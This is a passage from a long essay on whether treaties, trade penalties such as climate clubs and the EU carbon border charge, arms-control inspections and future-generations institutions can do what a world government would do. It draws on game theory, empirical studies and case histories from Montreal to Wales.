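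Barrett's caution about the Turkish government in the background still applies, and Alanya differs from world politics in other ways. A state that secretly built a decisive weapon might never have to face its neighbours as equals again, whereas no boat could use one good morning's catch to take over the whole fishery. States also can't take turns at owning oil fields or large armies, and they can hide a laboratory more easily than a fisher can hide a boat. Finally, the fishers could survive ten years of mistakes, because a bad season did not end the town.

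The method should therefore work best for problems where cheating is visible, repeated and not too profitable, such as sharing fish stocks or radio frequencies. It may also work where a few large powers can do most of what is needed. Somin argues that each would know the arrangement might collapse if it withdrew. Each would then do better to keep contributing, like the ten states when they discover cheating quickly. But the large powers could all keep their promises and still suffer a pandemic caused by a single laboratory in a small country.

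Supporters of a polycentric order don't all want weak global institutions. According to the World Government Research Network, the political theorist Daniele Archibugi would extend democracy by reforming international organisations and creating new ones, but explicitly rejects a full world government. A slightly stronger proposal would give a central authority power over the few technologies that might kill everyone and leave the rest to many separate governments. This would preserve most of the variety Hanson wants, and people could still leave a badly run country. It would not fully satisfy Waltz, because an authority able to shut down any laboratory on Earth would be worth fighting over even if it had no other powers.

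## Can agreements between states change what states do?

If states could voluntarily make demanding agreements and keep them, a world government would have much less to do. Many opponents of world government are counting on states to do this. Economists have worked out when such agreements should in theory hold, and other researchers have studied what happened after governments signed real ones.

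### Four members out of ten

In the example of ten states paying for disease detection, each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives every state 0.3. Suppose the states negotiate a treaty whose members always keep their word and decide together whether to contribute. Three members would each pay 1 and receive 0.9, so they would agree not to contribute. Four members would each pay 1 and receive 1.2, a net gain of 0.2 each. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing, and the state that left would gain 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth member would gain 0.5, but it would gain 1.2 by staying out. The treaty therefore settles at four members. Together the members gain 0.8 and the six outsiders gain 7.2, for a total of 8, compared with 20 if all ten states contributed.

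Barrett showed that the number of members in this model is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so four states join. Every state would rather be an outsider than a member. If the states had to decide one after another, the first six would refuse and leave the last four to sign.

His more discouraging result is that treaties attract the most members when there is least to gain. The cases in the table differ only in how much each contribution benefits every state.

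| Benefit to each state | Members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

In the first row, contributing is worthwhile only if all ten states do it, so the treaty would collapse if any state left. In the last row, two states gain by contributing regardless of what the other eight do, and those eight know this.

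Keohane hoped that repeated dealings would deter governments from cheating, because a cheat would lose the others' cooperation later. Barrett objects that the others could always renegotiate. Suppose one of ten contributors cheats for a year, and the agreed punishment is that it must contribute alone for the next year. The other nine would each receive 0.3 that year, but they would each receive 2 if they forgave the cheat and all ten contributed again. They would probably forgive it, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. In a world of only four such states, normal cooperation is worth 0.2 to each, which is less than the 0.3 each would receive during the punishment, so the other three would prefer to carry it out, and the limit on cooperation is again four states.

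The number of countries that join depends on the model. In a version published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Only three join the treaty, which raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Large agreements can also hold if patient governments believe that one departure would make all the others leave, but we cannot tell from game theory whether they would believe this.

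### Who would impose the penalty?

A fine of more than 0.7 on each state that failed to contribute would solve the original problem, since contributing would then be best for every state whatever the others did. A world government could collect the fine. Without one, states have to punish one another, and the punisher usually loses something too, such as trade. Suppose nine states contribute and the tenth refuses. Bringing it in would be worth 0.3 to each of the nine. If each lost 0.1 by imposing the penalty, all nine would gain by imposing it together, but each would do slightly better by leaving it to the other eight.

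A treaty can try to prevent free riding with a clause saying that it takes effect only when enough states have joined. If the clause required all ten states, each government would have a reason to sign, because its refusal would leave everybody with nothing. But the other nine could gain 1.7 each by going ahead without it, and a government that expects them to do so can refuse to sign. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mostly help governments to coordinate and do little to stop free riding.

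Such a clause would work better where a single gap makes the whole effort useless. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 paper on companies that make DNA to order, warns that unregulated suppliers anywhere could become safe havens. If screening in nine countries were useless without the tenth, the nine would have no reason to go ahead alone, which would give the tenth a strong reason to join. But screening in nine countries still makes an attack somewhat harder, so the tenth may be tempted to leave the work to them.

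Another remedy is to collect the penalty in advance. Jon Hovi and three colleagues proposed in *A Credible Compliance Enforcement System for the Climate Regime* (2012) that each government joining a climate treaty hand over a large deposit and lose part or all of it if it missed its target. In the ten-state example, a deposit of 0.8 would be enough, because cheating saves only 0.7. Nobody would have to start a trade war to punish a cheat, since it would already have handed over the money. But a government that doesn't want to be bound can refuse to pay the deposit. The members would also need to trust whoever held the money and decided who had cheated. And if cheating could give a country a decisive weapon, no government could afford a deposit large enough to deter it.

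### A club with tariffs

Countries may actually want to impose trade penalties, and the economist William Nordhaus based a climate proposal on this. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) includes a simple model in which a country acting only in its own interest sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by the country's share of world output. If the damage is $25 and the country produces a tenth of the world's output, it charges $2.50. The average price across all countries is about 12 per cent of what it should be.

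Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from countries outside the group. He simulated 44 versions of this arrangement with 15 countries and regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no country or region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Agreed carbon price per tonne | What happened with tariffs |
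|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent achieved almost all the possible gains |
| $50 | A tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of them |
| $100 | Even 10 per cent did not bring everyone in, and lower tariffs achieved very little |

His figures for the United States show why the tariff matters so much. He assumed a price of $25 and that all the other rich countries were already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion if it joined, because it could tax the remaining outsiders' goods. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out. Members therefore have a selfish reason to punish outsiders, at least while there are outsiders to tax.

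This depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumed that countries would change world trade rules to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation. He described the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and warned that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

The club also fails at the high carbon prices that would cut emissions most. In the model, a price of $50 cuts emissions by 36 per cent if everyone joins, and $100 cuts them by 72 per cent. But the cost of membership rises steeply with the price, while the trade lost by staying out remains the same, so at $100 most countries choose to pay the tariff. Iverson (2024) modelled a club with two levels, in which the United States and the EU set a carbon price and other countries face tariffs unless they charge a fixed fraction of it. This cuts emissions four and a half times as much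 as no coordination, but only a third as much as would be best for the world. It would also need the United States to take part, and the United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

### Europe's border charge

The EU has since built something a little like Nordhaus's club. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism makes importers pay for the emissions caused by producing certain goods abroad. According to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the aims are to stop production from moving to countries with looser rules and to encourage cleaner industry outside the EU. The full system began on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The law firm CMS's *EU CBAM* (2026) gives the first price as €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide. As of early December 2026, importers know roughly what they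 will owe, but they will not start buying certificates until 2027. HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* gives September 2027 as the deadline for their first declarations, which cover 2026.

The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the exporting country. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €150 (leaving aside a reduction that applies while EU producers still receive free permits). If the exporting country has its own carbon price of €30, the importer deducts €60 and owes €90. The total cost is the same, but €60 goes to the exporting country's government instead of Europe. In *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, Fischer and Mehling (2026) say that encouraging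 carbon prices abroad is arguably the charge's most important effect on the climate.

However, SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that the deduction applies only if the foreign carbon price also covers goods sold at home. A country that sends a tenth of its steel to Europe would have to price the carbon from the other nine-tenths too, which may cost its industry more than the government is willing to impose. The rules recognise carbon pricing in China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Turkey, among others, but the EU's charge didn't necessarily prompt these schemes. South Korea's began in 2015, long before the charge.

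Exporters can also avoid the charge without cutting emissions. A company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) calls "resource shuffling". Or it can turn the steel into furniture, which the charge does not yet cover. *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) reports that on 1 December EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products from 2028 and to strengthen enforcement. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that this should raise the yearly value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The deal would also allow temporary exemptions if the charge caused severe harm inside the EU, so the negotiators evidently expect that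 it might sometimes hurt their own side too much.

Norway and Iceland will join the EU's carbon border scheme in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. Both already belong to the European Economic Area, so we can learn little from their joining about whether the charge could attract a country that had been reluctant to price carbon.

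Europe's behaviour also fits the theory badly. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output, so by Nordhaus's formula a purely selfish EU would charge its companies €75 a tonne only if each tonne did about €450 of damage worldwide, many times the values he used. European governments may be acting partly from conviction, or to please their voters. Models that leave out such motives will underestimate what some states are willing to do.

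### What happens after states sign

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest study of real agreements, and it took ten years. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. They then combined the estimates from the 82 better ones. Trade and finance were the only areas where treaties consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Treaties with ways to enforce them were also an exception to this general failure.

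This is the best general evidence available, and it supports doubts that signatures alone change much. But 224 studies can cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and researchers probably prefer to study the famous ones. Governments also choose which treaties to join. A simple comparison between countries that signed an anti-pollution treaty and those that didn't would exaggerate its effect if the signatories were already cutting their emissions, and could make the treaty look useless or harmful if they signed because their air was getting worse. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) reports that, based on the study's findings, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably increased child labour. The increase may be real, but governments that sign such a convention may also start counting child workers more carefully.

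A treaty can also help countries that never join it, for instance by making clean technology cheaper. A comparison of members with non-members would miss that benefit.

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend enforcement mechanisms as a way to make treaties more effective. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because governments that don't want to be bound will vote against the mechanism. Enforcement may also look more effective than it is if governments accept it mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. It is easier in trade than in most other areas, because a country can close its market to one offender and keep trading with everyone else, whereas it can't withhold a stable climate from just one neighbour. Members can enforce a treaty on each other without a world government, so the finding about enforcement doesn't favour either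 side of the dispute over world government.

### Keeping easy promises

Governments seldom break their treaties. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a sign that states feel bound by international law and that formal sanctions are rarely needed. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that states comply because they mostly avoid agreements that would require much of them.

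The rate of compliance with a treaty is a poor measure of whether it works. Countries that would have cut their emissions by 5 per cent anyway will all comply with a treaty that requires 5 per cent, but the treaty achieves nothing. If the same countries promise 30 per cent and manage 15, they all break the treaty, but it has trebled their cuts.

Barrett thinks both sides of this argument neglect the states that never join. In his example, a treaty with four members out of ten captures less than half of the possible gain, even assuming that every member keeps its promises perfectly. He also argues that a treaty able to stop members from leaving needs little extra to stop them from cheating. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty large enough to stop it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Nearly universal membership can also hide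 the problem, if states all signed because they agreed to do very little.

### The ozone layer

Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and its members have phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol bans members from trading in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement.

Barrett explains that the trade restrictions were believable because the members had their own reasons to block the trade. If only some countries had stopped making the chemicals, factories would have moved to the others, and the ozone layer would have gone on thinning. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Russia gave way. Rich countries also paid poor countries for the cost of switching, which made it fairer to threaten the poor countries with sanctions. The parties also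 threatened to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and never had to impose that ban. A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, so counting sanctions is a poor way to judge whether they matter.

Montreal was also an easy case in one respect. Barrett thinks a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other had acted. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving. In 1999, Barrett doubted that the same method could work for climate change, because making almost anything causes some emissions, and he thought it virtually impossible to calculate them for each traded product. The EU is now attempting this calculation for a limited range of goods. Its default figures alone fill more than 2,400 pages, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of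 The EU CBAM* (2026).

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Monitoring stations elsewhere could measure the gas in the air, so nobody needed permission to inspect a factory. Cheating on an agreement to restrict work on dangerous viruses would be harder to detect, because a laboratory doing that work gives off nothing that a station in another country could measure.

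### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the other members' nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

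It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. Many members never wanted a bomb. Others, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to account for the likelihood that governments with little interest in a bomb were more willing to join, and still found that membership made states less likely to seek one. Their result depends on how well they could estimate what governments wanted before signing, but it is a reason not to assume that the poor average record of security treaties applies to this one.

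Inspectors have also failed. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency checked only the material Iraq had declared. States then negotiated an extra protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each government can decide whether to accept it. When inspectors find a violation, the agency can only report it. In June 2025 its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after that. Both were individual states acting for their own reasons, and weaker countries can't rely on other states to do that.

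### The secret Soviet programme

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. It therefore complied in the way Downs and his colleagues had in mind, by keeping a promise to do what it had already decided to do. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

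In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites.

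This is some of the strongest evidence against relying on promises alone. For almost two decades, the Soviet Union broke a treaty it had helped to create, on a matter that might one day threaten everyone. It is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, since the convention had none. If Alibek's colleagues shared his belief, inspections might have removed one of their reasons for cheating. But the Soviet Union might never have signed a convention that included them.

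### When inspection is dangerous

States may have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if they mean to comply with an arms agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough openness to show that nobody is cheating, but that the same openness can make a state easier to attack. For example, a country allowed to keep 100 missiles might hide them so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. To be sure that it has no more, inspectors would have to search everywhere, and they would then know where the 100 were.

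Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors. Its leaders had some reason to fear the inspections, because American intelligence used them to spy on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations in December 1998.

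States can agree on a limit more easily when they can check it from a distance. By 1972, when the first treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles was signed, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The treaty limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, which satellites couldn't detect.

The deposits and tariffs discussed earlier, however large, won't help if nobody can tell who has cheated, and a government won't admit inspectors who might help its enemies destroy it. A world government would not have this problem once it had disarmed its members, but it would face the same problem while disarming them, because it would have to inspect states that were still armed.

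### What could settle the dispute?

Europe's border charge is an unusually good test because some countries sell far more of the covered goods to the EU than others do. If the most exposed countries introduce or raise carbon prices faster than similar but less exposed countries, and the gap appears only after the charge begins, the charge is probably the cause. If the exposed countries retaliate, or their companies merely send Europe their cleanest steel, Nordhaus's results will look much too optimistic.

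To learn whether treaties in general change policy, researchers would need to know what governments would have done without them. Archives can sometimes show this decades later, as Iraqi and Soviet records have. Researchers could also compare similar treaties with and without enforcement, especially where the difference was unrelated to how much the members cared. Such evidence could show that treaties often change policy, but not that they are reliable enough to prevent a pandemic that one hidden laboratory could cause.

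Agreements on dangers of that kind depend heavily on whether inspectors can confirm that a site is safe without learning anything an enemy could use. This is also the main technical problem in proposals for inspecting AI data centres. Rival governments could test such inspections at a few sites before agreeing to any limits. If inspectors could do this even when people tried hard to cheat, the case for world government would lose one of its main arguments. If every attempt either missed the cheating or gave away secrets, opponents of world government would have to explain how separate states could trust one another with such technologies.

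## Do institutions built for the future keep serving it?

Ministers who sign a treaty or pass a reform have usually left office long before anyone can tell whether it worked. Their successors can repeal it, cut its budget, or keep it and use it for something else. The incentive approach therefore works over the long run only if later governments have their own reasons to maintain what earlier ones set up.

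Those reasons look weak at present. John and MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead because of ignorance, weak motives and bad rules. A mayor deciding whether to build a flood wall might face all three. She can't tell how much rain will fall in forty years, so she sensibly gives more weight to benefits she can predict. She also cares more about people she knows than about people who don't exist yet. Even if she overcomes both problems, the wall will raise taxes before the next election and may not prevent any damage until long after it. And if voters expect the next mayor to spend the flood money on something else, they won't want to pay the extra tax now. This is a commitment problem like the one between states, except that here a government can't bind its successors.

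### Four reforms

The mildest of John and MacAskill's four proposals is to set up research institutions inside government but independent of ministers. They would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. A minister who ignored a published warning would risk blame from voters later, and the law could require legislators to read and answer each report. One precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

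Posterity impact assessments would resemble the environmental assessments that many developers already have to write. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next few years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. In a "soft" version, the only penalty for a harmful bill would be embarrassment when opponents read the estimate. In a "hard" version, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium now to cover the expected damage, even if it was sixty years away. John and MacAskill don't want assessors to discount harm just because it is far away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $100 million of damage a century from now would count as only about $5 million.

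They also want a permanent "futures assembly" to advise the government on behalf of future generations. It would have 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lottery and paid a high salary for about two years. Members would not need votes or donations, so they could recommend a policy that is unpopular now but would be useful in 2060. Politicians could reject the advice but would have to explain why they had overruled a representative sample of the public. No government has tried this, but Ireland's citizens' assembly, which began work on a range of subjects in 2016, prompted the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

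The most radical proposal, which John and MacAskill call speculative, is an upper house for future generations that would have to approve every law. Its members too would be chosen by lottery, some from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how well things turned out decades later. In one version, the house sitting at that time would set the pensions, knowing that a later house would judge it in the same way. But this would reinforce whatever members expected their successors to like. If everyone expected the next house to reward low taxes, each house would have a reason to vote for low taxes, and no member would gain by returning to the original purpose of serving future generations.

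### Who would the new bodies serve?

The physicist Jess Riedel criticised the paper in 2020 for neglecting public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. He asked how the research institutions would keep out present-day interest groups, and why assembly members would help future people when nobody would enforce their mandate or tell them how well they had done. He suspected that people would use posterity assessments, as they use environmental ones, to block projects they disliked for other reasons. Opponents of a housing estate, for example, could probably find a way it might harm people in the twenty-second century, and nobody could soon disprove the claim.

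John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent turnover would make them harder to capture. He assumed that nearly everyone already cares somewhat about the future, and that this concern would have more influence without elections, donors and party loyalties. He didn't expect the assembly to make its members care more. Most members would also live for decades, much longer than an election cycle. He found the objection to impact assessments the hardest to answer. He suggested that an independent body could write them, but he remained unsure.

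His reply is fairly convincing for the next few decades. It is much less so for the next few centuries, because a forty-year-old member has a personal interest in 2060 but none in 2160. Professional associations aren't neutral either. An association of virologists might hesitate to choose a researcher who wanted to close half its members' laboratories.

### Protection that present voters would pay for

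Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that protecting present people comes to nearly the same thing as protecting future people. If so, governments might not need anyone to represent future people. They start from Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. Each of these catastrophes, as they define them, would kill at least five billion people, so the average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

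US government agencies commonly value preventing one expected death at a little over $10 million. If a programme cut the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent for 340 million Americans, it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $3.4 trillion. The programme could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit would still be about $340 billion.

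Shulman and Thornley conclude that a policy based on such tests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future people. Vaccines and safer laboratories protect both people alive now and future people. But refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster do little for most people alive now, so Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund them only as far as voters were willing to pay. They also think voters would never accept the extreme sacrifices that the second policy might require.

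If they are right, this protection should be less likely to lose its purpose, because each new generation of voters would have its own reason to pay for it. But more than half of the estimated risk comes from AI, and Shulman and Thornley call those figures the most speculative. Their argument also covers only dangers to people now alive, so it gives a government little reason to prevent a bad lock-in in 2200 or the slow competition that worries Assadi.

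John and MacAskill's diagnosis partly explains why governments haven't already taken such a bargain. Voters rarely notice a pandemic that didn't happen, so they have no reason to thank anyone for preventing it. Even a government that served only present people might therefore need an office that made it look beyond the next election.

### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills in fields such as health and the environment, but not on defence or foreign policy. He couldn't veto anything, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and Shoham and a colleague later explained that the threat of delay gave the office bargaining power. Some members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about interference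 in their work. The Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and repealed the law a few years later.

Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, to a similar post in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, could call on people to stop damaging the environment, and could take part in court cases. He opposed a NATO radar station planned for a protected hill near Pécs, as local campaigners had done for years, and the Supreme Court blocked it in 2010. A new constitution merged the country's specialised commissioners into one office in 2012. A deputy there still speaks for future generations, but has much less power to act alone.

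John and MacAskill infer that offices with decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive for long, and that reformers should start with milder ones. This is a reasonable guess, but two cases can't establish it. Hungary's new government was reorganising much of the state, so Fülöp's office might have gone even if it had offended nobody. Mild powers don't guarantee survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment could only write reports, and Congress still stopped funding it in 1995.

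### Wales

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations Act, passed in 2015, requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The Commissioner advises these bodies and can formally review what they do. A body under review must follow the Commissioner's recommendations or explain publicly why it won't.

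By March 2026 Commissioners had used the review power only twice, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The government appoints and pays the Commissioner, and an accounting rule stops the office from saving up money for reviews. The committee called this unacceptable. It wants the next government to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, and letting Commissioners start legal challenges. Appointment by the Senedd would make less difference when the governing party or coalition held most of the seats.

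The evidence on results is mixed. The committee heard that the Act had created new teams and brought long-term thinking into more decisions. But in 2025 Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, found that some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. One think tank warned the committee of "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. The Act stresses preventing problems early, yet the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that the health service had cut funding for preventive measures as it struggled to treat people who were already ill.

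Supporters' best-known example is from June 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a 14-mile motorway around Newport, although the government had spent over £100 million on it and a public inquiry had supported it. Emily Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, reports that the current Commissioner, Derek Walker, says the Act helped to protect the habitats on the route. It may have, but the expected cost had also risen above £1.6 billion, which might have been enough on its own to stop the road. Several witnesses, including a former Commissioner, told the Senedd committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision.

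Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. However, Stephen Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that a seaweed farm relied on the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence, which seems to be at least one small exception.

Some Welsh organisations like the gentle approach and think tougher enforcement would make public bodies concentrate on compliance instead of doing the work well. The gentle approach may also have helped the office last. But the office's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because Labour led the Welsh government continuously until May 2026, and the office has only just begun to work with a government led by another party, Plaid Cymru. In *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), the Commissioner welcomed some of the new government's commitments, which match his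 own recommendations. He had no power to order a pause in approving AI data centres, but in November he called for one until there was national guidance on their energy and water use, as Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

### How long do international organisations last?

In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer existed. Her later work suggests that wars and other outside shocks often end them, and that young organisations and those with few members are especially vulnerable.

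An organisation's work doesn't always end when the organisation dissolves. When the League of Nations dissolved in 1946, it handed its buildings, archives and some of its tasks to the United Nations. Counting dissolved organisations can therefore exaggerate how much states lose.

Counting the institutions that survive also overstates success, because some survive without doing their jobs. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined whether international economic organisations were still doing theirs. About 52 per cent were, about 38 per cent were "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals, and about 10 per cent were effectively dead. Gray found that organisations were more likely to keep working well when their staff had some independence from member governments and when they could recruit good people. Many of the organisations were regional trade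 bodies, so the proportions may be different for nuclear inspectorates, for example. But a biological inspectorate could decay in the same way if its members kept paying for an annual meeting but stopped letting inspectors into their laboratories.

### Very old institutions

Some institutions have lasted far longer than any modern international body. Iceland's parliament first met in 930, and Al-Azhar, the centre of Islamic learning in Cairo, dates from about 970. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites both as evidence that institutions can, in rare cases, pursue their original missions for a very long time.

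The Fatimids, a Shia dynasty, founded Al-Azhar and used it to teach their own branch of Islam. After Saladin overthrew them in the twelfth century, it became a Sunni institution, and it has long been one of the most respected in the Sunni world. Its founders would probably have seen this as a disaster. Iceland's parliament lost most of its power to foreign kings in the thirteenth century, and the Danish crown closed it from 1800 until the 1840s. These examples are institutions that survived. Nobody has a list of the schools and assemblies founded in the tenth century that vanished within a generation.

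Economists have looked for the effects of old institutions more systematically. Founders Pledge describes research finding that places with older states have higher incomes today, other things being equal, and that Roman roads may still affect how rich an area is.

Morgan Kelly, an economic historian, thinks much of this research overstates its evidence. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in income, climate and much else, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. If a researcher compares 100 districts that form ten clusters of almost identical districts, she has only about ten observations. If she treats them as 100, she will underestimate her margin of error by a factor of about three, and a coincidence can look like a firm result.

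In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable in each with noise, random numbers that varied smoothly across the map as real conditions do. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the history had. A strong statistical result in this field is therefore poor evidence unless the researchers have accounted for the tendency of neighbouring places to be alike. Some of the findings may still be correct, and the past may still have lasting effects.

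Even sound evidence of long-lasting effects might give reformers little encouragement. The Romans built roads largely to move troops. If those roads make some towns richer today, the builders influenced the distant future, but they didn't intend this effect and couldn't have predicted it.

### When later events cancel the effect

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) offers a way to calculate how much a reformer should expect to achieve if later events may undo her work. In its model, an action makes some good state of the world more likely at a starting date, and the difference lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event" cancels it. A negative event destroys the good state, while a positive one brings it about even for those who would otherwise have lacked it.

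Suppose reformers set up an honest court. A coup might abolish it after eighty years, which would be a negative event. Or the court might survive, but other people would have set up a similar one at that point anyway. In both cases the reformers' work makes no difference after the eighty years, even though the court still exists in the second.

If events that would cancel the effect occur at a constant rate of *r* a year, the share of the expected effect that remains after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*).

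| Cancellation rate per year | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years | Total, in years of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost nothing | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 10,000 |

At 1 per cent a year, an institution that does the same amount of good every year is worth only about a hundred years of that good, however long humanity survives, so the size of the far future hardly matters when deciding whether to found it.

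If humanity settles space, the number of stars within reach, and so the value at stake, would grow roughly with the cube of time. Cutting the cancellation rate to a tenth would then multiply the total value by about ten thousand instead of ten. At any constant cancellation rate, though, exponential decay eventually outpaces that growth. Tarsney concludes that work on the far future looks good if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions the case for it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

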